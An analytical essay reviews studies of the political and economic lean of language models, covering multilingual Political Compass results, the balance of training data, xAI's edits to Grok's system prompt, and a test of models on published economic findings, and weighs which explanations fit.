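In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested models on 1,498 questions about American public opinion. As Gurgurov and colleagues summarize the result, base models leaned conservative, and models post-trained with human ratings had shifted left. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that evaluations of this kind find models trained with such ratings closest to liberal, high-income and well-educated respondents.

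Those groups don't agree about economics, since high earners are usually to the right of the public on redistribution. A model can still score as closest to all of them if the comparison pools many subjects. Suppose a questionnaire has nine social questions and one economic one. On each social question the model is 5 points closer to high earners than to low earners, and on the economic question it is 15 points closer to low earners. Averaged over all ten questions, the model is 3 points closer to high earners.

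Comparisons with political parties fit the class-and-party reading better. Gurgurov and colleagues report that Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) put 630 statements from European voting advice websites to ChatGPT and found an overlap of more than 72% with the Green parties of Germany and the Netherlands. Green parties attract educated left-wing voters, so this is roughly the overlap one would expect if ChatGPT resembled those voters. But the statements cover many subjects, and agreement about the climate could account for much of the overlap.

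The models don't share all the views of educated left voters either. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, most models had only a very weak stance on law and order, and Gurgurov and colleagues cite earlier work that found models left-wing on climate but right-wing on law and order. If the models had simply copied these voters' outlook, they should take their side on law and order too.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) comes closest to isolating an economic subject. The researchers asked models to answer as individual survey respondents in China and the United States, then compared the answers with those of real people. On capitalism in China, accuracy varied most with income and education. DeepSeek-V3 poorly predicted the views of people without a degree and of people on low incomes, who make up 43.9% of the population. When the prompt described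 someone on a low income, Qwen2.5 gave the same response 99.89% of the time, whatever else the prompt said about them.

This shows that the two models contain little information about what poorer Chinese people think of capitalism. A model could give very left-wing answers and still represent the views of the poor crudely, so this doesn't mean that the models lean toward the views of the rich.

A similar caution applies to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Its researchers trained four models on the choices that half of their participants had made between pairs of options, then had the models predict the other half's choices. The best model was right 77% of the time and the others about 70%. All four predicted college-educated participants more accurately than the rest, even after the researchers balanced the training data. The models may have absorbed an educated outlook,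 but graduates may also be easier to predict, if more of them follow politics and hold consistent views.

No published study appears to have compared models' own economic answers with those of separate income, education and party groups. The best evidence that models don't answer like high earners is ChatGPT's answer on income differences, which was to the left of the European public's.

### The same questions in fourteen languages

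The models' economic lean should be clearest in English if they learned it from the party politics of English-speaking countries, but equally clear in every language if they learned it from moral truths or research findings.

Gurgurov and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to seven openly available models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions in each. Economic scores differed between languages in all seven models. Of the 91 possible language pairs, the number with clearly different economic scores ranged from two in the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 44 in the larger Aya-Expanse model. Answers in English were often among the furthest left. Those in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian tended to stay nearer the centre or move to the right, even in larger models, which leaned further left overall.

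Missing answers explain at most some of the differences in economic scores between languages. The larger Aya-Expanse model failed to give a usable answer about 35 times as often in Persian as in English. But the Qwen models answered nearly every statement in every language, and their scores still differed.

The scores for individual languages come from an older study, *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc, 2025), which tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro in the same 14 languages. Both models have long since been replaced. Of the 28 economic scores, 27 were left of the midpoint. The table averages the study's results by country group. Negative scores are left-wing on the economic axis and liberal on the social one.

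| Languages | ChatGPT-3.5, economic | ChatGPT-3.5, social | Gemini 1.0 Pro, economic | Gemini 1.0 Pro, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish | −3.8 | −4.3 | −4.4 | −4.5 |
| Bulgarian, Czech, Polish, Romanian, Russian, Slovenian | −3.2 | −3.7 | −4.4 | −4.5 |
| Turkish | −3.6 | −3.2 | −5.6 | −4.3 |
| Persian | +0.3 | +2.3 | −3.0 | −3.3 |

The second row is the test that the class-and-party reading suggested for formerly communist countries, where left-wing economics tends to go with cultural conservatism. In all six languages, both models combined left-wing economics with liberal social views instead, so they probably didn't get this combination from local opinion. Western political writing is an obvious possible source, but the result doesn't confirm it, because a model that had found the right answers to moral or factual questions wouldn't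 follow local opinion either.

The differences between languages are harder to reconcile with that second possibility. ChatGPT's economic score, for example, was −5.9 in Spanish and −1.5 in Czech. Local political culture doesn't explain the differences well either. The smaller Aya-Expanse model's answers in Turkish were on the right, while Gemini's answers in Turkish were among its furthest left. If Turkish text carried one political outlook, the models' answers in Turkish should be more alike.

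Some of the variation may reflect how well a model understands each language. Languages with more left-wing economic scores also had more liberal social scores, with a correlation of about 0.8 for Gemini and 0.7 for ChatGPT with Persian excluded. This suggests that some languages are more strongly associated with a combined set of left-wing economic and liberal social views. But a model that misunderstands the statements will score closer to zero on both axes, which would produce the same correlation.

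ChatGPT's Persian result, the only one on the right, may have come from giving much the same reply to almost every statement. Its average reply in each of the test's six subject areas was between 2.67 and 3.00 on a four-point scale. The economic statements are balanced between left and right, so uniform replies would put its economic score close to zero, which matches its actual score.

### When the lean appears in training

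The multilingual tests used finished assistants. To find out where the lean begins, researchers can compare these with base models, which have only learned to predict text. Rozado found that base models scored close to the centre on questionnaires but leaned mildly left on his three other measures (vocabulary, policy recommendations and warmth towards public figures). In his combined ranking, every base model was less biased than every chatbot.

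Rozado suspects that the questionnaire results understate the lean, because base models often answer incoherently and incoherent answers average out near the middle. The same noise could hide a lean to the right, such as the one Santurkar and colleagues found on American poll questions. The safest conclusion is that base models lean less strongly than chatbots, in a direction that depends on the measure.

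Ceron and colleagues took random samples from the training text of three openly documented models and used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They could also examine post-training, but only for OLMo 3. Its post-training used example conversations, then pairs of answers with the preferred one marked.

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
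|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, later pre-training on filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Post-training text contains less politics than pre-training text but is much more one-sided. The labels probably understate the imbalance, because the labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. To check the result without labelling documents, the researchers counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets in three of the pre-training collections, and again found more from the left.

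The results were more mixed on economic subjects. Both kinds of post-training text were significantly more one-sided than the pre-training text on the welfare state, but the stance on market-friendly economic policy was stronger in the pre-training text. Right-leaning documents discussed markets and taxation a lot, while left-leaning ones often discussed affordable housing, renewable energy and minority rights. A model may therefore learn about taxes and housing from different mixes of writers.

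Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in the training text with the models' stances on eight policy areas and found an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already 0.92 between OLMo's base model and its main pre-training text, and it reached 0.96 for the version trained on example conversations. They conclude that the link between the text and the models' opinions forms largely during pre-training.

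Their evidence supports that conclusion less firmly than the high correlations suggest. Each correlation comes from only eight policy areas, and the pre-training collections are so similar (the average correlation between them is 0.96) that OLMo would probably match Falcon's pre-training text nearly as well as its own. The comparison does establish that the base model's stances already point in the same direction as the finished assistant's; post-training then made them stronger.

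All of this fits the class-and-party reading, but it doesn't show which group the writers belong to. A document can be labeled left-leaning whether a party activist wrote it or it summarizes research that supports a left-wing policy.

### What a developer can change

A developer can also shift a model's answers deliberately. Rozado tested two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, that were further trained on politically one-sided text, and each scored on its intended side in his questionnaires.

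Developers can also change a model's answers with a written instruction, which is quicker and cheaper than retraining it. They usually put such instructions in a system prompt, a hidden text placed before the user's question. In 2025 xAI repeatedly rewrote the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok, after the company's owner, Elon Musk, complained about particular answers. According to New England Public Media (2025), Grok's answer to one user was that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates. In July, as Fortune (2025) reported, xAI gave Grok new instructions to assume that some information from the media is biased.

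The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, under each of the old system prompts. By 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly those about government or the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

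The economic answers therefore moved more readily in the direction Musk wanted than the social ones did. Yet the instructions described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* told Grok to be "politically incorrect" and not to trust the mainstream media blindly, without mentioning taxes or welfare. Grok had probably learned from its training text that people who talk this way also tend to favour smaller government. An issue package would work this way inside a model, with a cue about one subject also changing its answers on another. This doesn't explain the social answers that moved left, because the same package should have pulled them to the right as well.

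xAI also sells businesses a version without these instructions. On the same questions, The Decoder reports, that version gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Companies with very different owners thus seem to end up with similar models unless they intervene, which makes the owners' own politics an unlikely source of the usual lean.

Gurgurov and colleagues moved a small Llama model's position on the Political Compass Test in a chosen direction without changing its instructions or training it further. They recorded the model's internal activity while it processed liberal and conservative texts, calculated the average difference between the two, and added a multiple of that difference to its activity as it answered the test. The texts were in English, but the method also worked in French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish, which suggests that the model represents "liberal"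 and "conservative" in much the same way across languages. The side effects were sometimes severe. Pushing the model towards liberal answers in Turkish raised the average number of unusable replies from less than one to about 33.

These experiments show that an economic lean is adjustable, but not that developers created it on purpose. They also don't show whether the original or the adjusted answers are closer to the truth.

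### Whether models lean left because the evidence does

Another possible explanation, from Gurgurov and colleagues, is that models reflect an academic or expert consensus that is closer to progressive views on many issues. For example, if economists have mostly found that minimum wages do little harm to employment, a model trained on their research will tend to support minimum wages even if it hasn't picked up anyone's political views.

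*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* provides the best test of this idea because it tests models on published results rather than opinions. It uses 10,490 causal findings from leading economics and finance journals. For each finding, the models saw a short description of the setting, the cause and the outcome, and had to predict whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed.

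To find the politically contested cases, the researchers asked four other models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, what a supporter of government intervention would expect and what a supporter of free markets would expect. After a majority vote, the two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. In a typical case, the market side expects a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while the intervention side expects employment to hold up. The published result matched the intervention side in 507 of the contested cases and the market side in 371.

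The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the two groups:

*gap* = accuracy when the result favours intervention − accuracy when it favours the market

The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models. It averaged 8.5 percentage points for closed models, which are available only through their developers, and 14.2 points for open ones, which anyone can download. A second measure, the error tilt, is the number of mistakes towards intervention minus the number towards the market, as a share of all mistakes. It was positive for 15 models. The table shows some of the results.

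| Model | Accurate on intervention results | Accurate on market results | Gap, in points | Error tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3% |
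| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2% |

The gap was largest in health care, at 20.2 points, followed by welfare and redistribution at 14.7. In trade it was only 1.0, though just 38 of the contested findings were about trade. The small gap in trade is consistent with other studies in which models mostly opposed tariffs.

The overall gap persisted across five other versions of the prompt, so it isn't a quirk of the wording. Harder questions don't fully explain it either. When the researchers paired findings that shared a field and a difficulty rating, the average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. This check is weaker than it looks because GPT-5-mini, one of the models with a gap, supplied the difficulty ratings.

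### How much of the gap is earned

A gap of this kind doesn't prove bias, because 57.7% of the usable findings favoured intervention. Anyone who knows this and is unsure about a particular case has good reason to guess intervention more often than not.

Suppose a forecaster knows the answer in some cases and guesses in the rest, which make up a share *u* of the total. In those cases it guesses intervention 57.7% of the time and the market 42.3% of the time. Its accuracy will be

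- (1 − *u*) + 0.577*u* on results that favour intervention;
- (1 − *u*) + 0.423*u* on results that favour the market.

The gap is the difference, 0.154*u*. Closed models averaged 72.5% and 64.1% on the two groups. The forecaster would match that accuracy by guessing in about 63% of cases, which would give it a gap of 9.8 points, slightly more than the closed models' 8.5. Open models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. To match them, the forecaster would have to guess in 82% of cases, which would give it a gap of 12.6 points, slightly less than their 14.2.

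The calculation is rough because it leaves out replies of "no effect" and "mixed", but it suggests that an accurate sense of how such findings usually turn out could produce most of the gap. The error tilt is a better sign of a lean beyond that. A forecaster who guessed in these proportions would make about as many mistakes towards intervention (0.577*u* × 371) as towards the market (0.423*u* × 507), so the tilt would be close to zero. Closed models averaged a nearly balanced +2.3%, while open models averaged +7.3%.

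The extra tilt may come from post-training, judging by two Qwen models tested before and after it. The base models already had gaps of 11.5 and 9.9 points, but their mistakes were almost evenly balanced, with tilts of −2.0% and +1.9%. After post-training, the gaps were 16.4 and 20.3 points and the tilts were +9.6% and +16.9%. In this one family, pre-training seems to have given the models roughly the balance of the published research, and post-training then moved them further towards intervention. The researchers note that instruction training made the models more accurate overall but did not remove the asymmetry.

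The 57.7% figure is also open to question. Language models decided what each side would expect, and the prompt gave them the paper's title, so they may sometimes have remembered its result. If they tended to credit the intervention side with whichever expectation seemed more sensible, they would have inflated its share of correct predictions. Two economics professors reviewed 126 classifications and accepted 94% and 98% of them, but they were approving labels they had already seen, which is easier than producing their own.

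Published studies also aren't a random sample of the effects of economic policies, because economists choose which policies to study and striking results are easier to publish. A model could therefore match the literature perfectly and still be wrong about how often intervention works.

Results from the newest models in the study weaken the idea that the political lean comes from mistaken beliefs about cause and effect. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast were the three most accurate models on contested findings, and all three had gaps close to zero. If overrating intervention caused the lean, models like these should lean less. Opinion tests have shown little sign of that so far, since larger and newer models have tended to be further left, but few studies have given both kinds of test to the same models.

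Research can't supply a whole economic outlook. A study can show that a benefit reduces poverty by 2% and employment by 1%, but whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on one's values. ChatGPT's agreement that government should reduce income differences is a value judgment, so evidence can't make it correct. Evidence therefore explains the models' answers best on narrow policy questions, such as tariffs, and worst on broad questions of principle.

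### Results that fit more than one explanation

Of these results, only the pooled resemblance to high-income respondents suggests that models have absorbed high earners' economic views. The table compares the other explanations.

| Result | Educated left's issue package | Published research | Moral progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT overlaps with Green parties | Expected | Possible, especially on climate | Expected |
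| Very weak stance on law and order | Not expected | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Left-wing and socially liberal answers in the languages of formerly communist countries | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| Economic scores differ between languages | Possible | Not expected | Not expected |
| Post-training increases the tilt towards intervention | Expected if its designers share the package | Not expected | No clear prediction |
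| Almost no gap on trade | Not clearly expected | Expected | No clear prediction |
| Large gaps on health care and welfare | Expected | Partly expected | No clear prediction |

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could train copies of one base model on ratings from different groups: graduates who vote left, graduates who vote right, and people without degrees from both sides. If the resulting models differed on taxes and welfare according to who had rated them, the raters' politics would be the main cause. If they all ended up equally far to the left, the cause would have to lie in their shared training text. Researchers would then need to find out how much of that text was political argument and how much was economic research.
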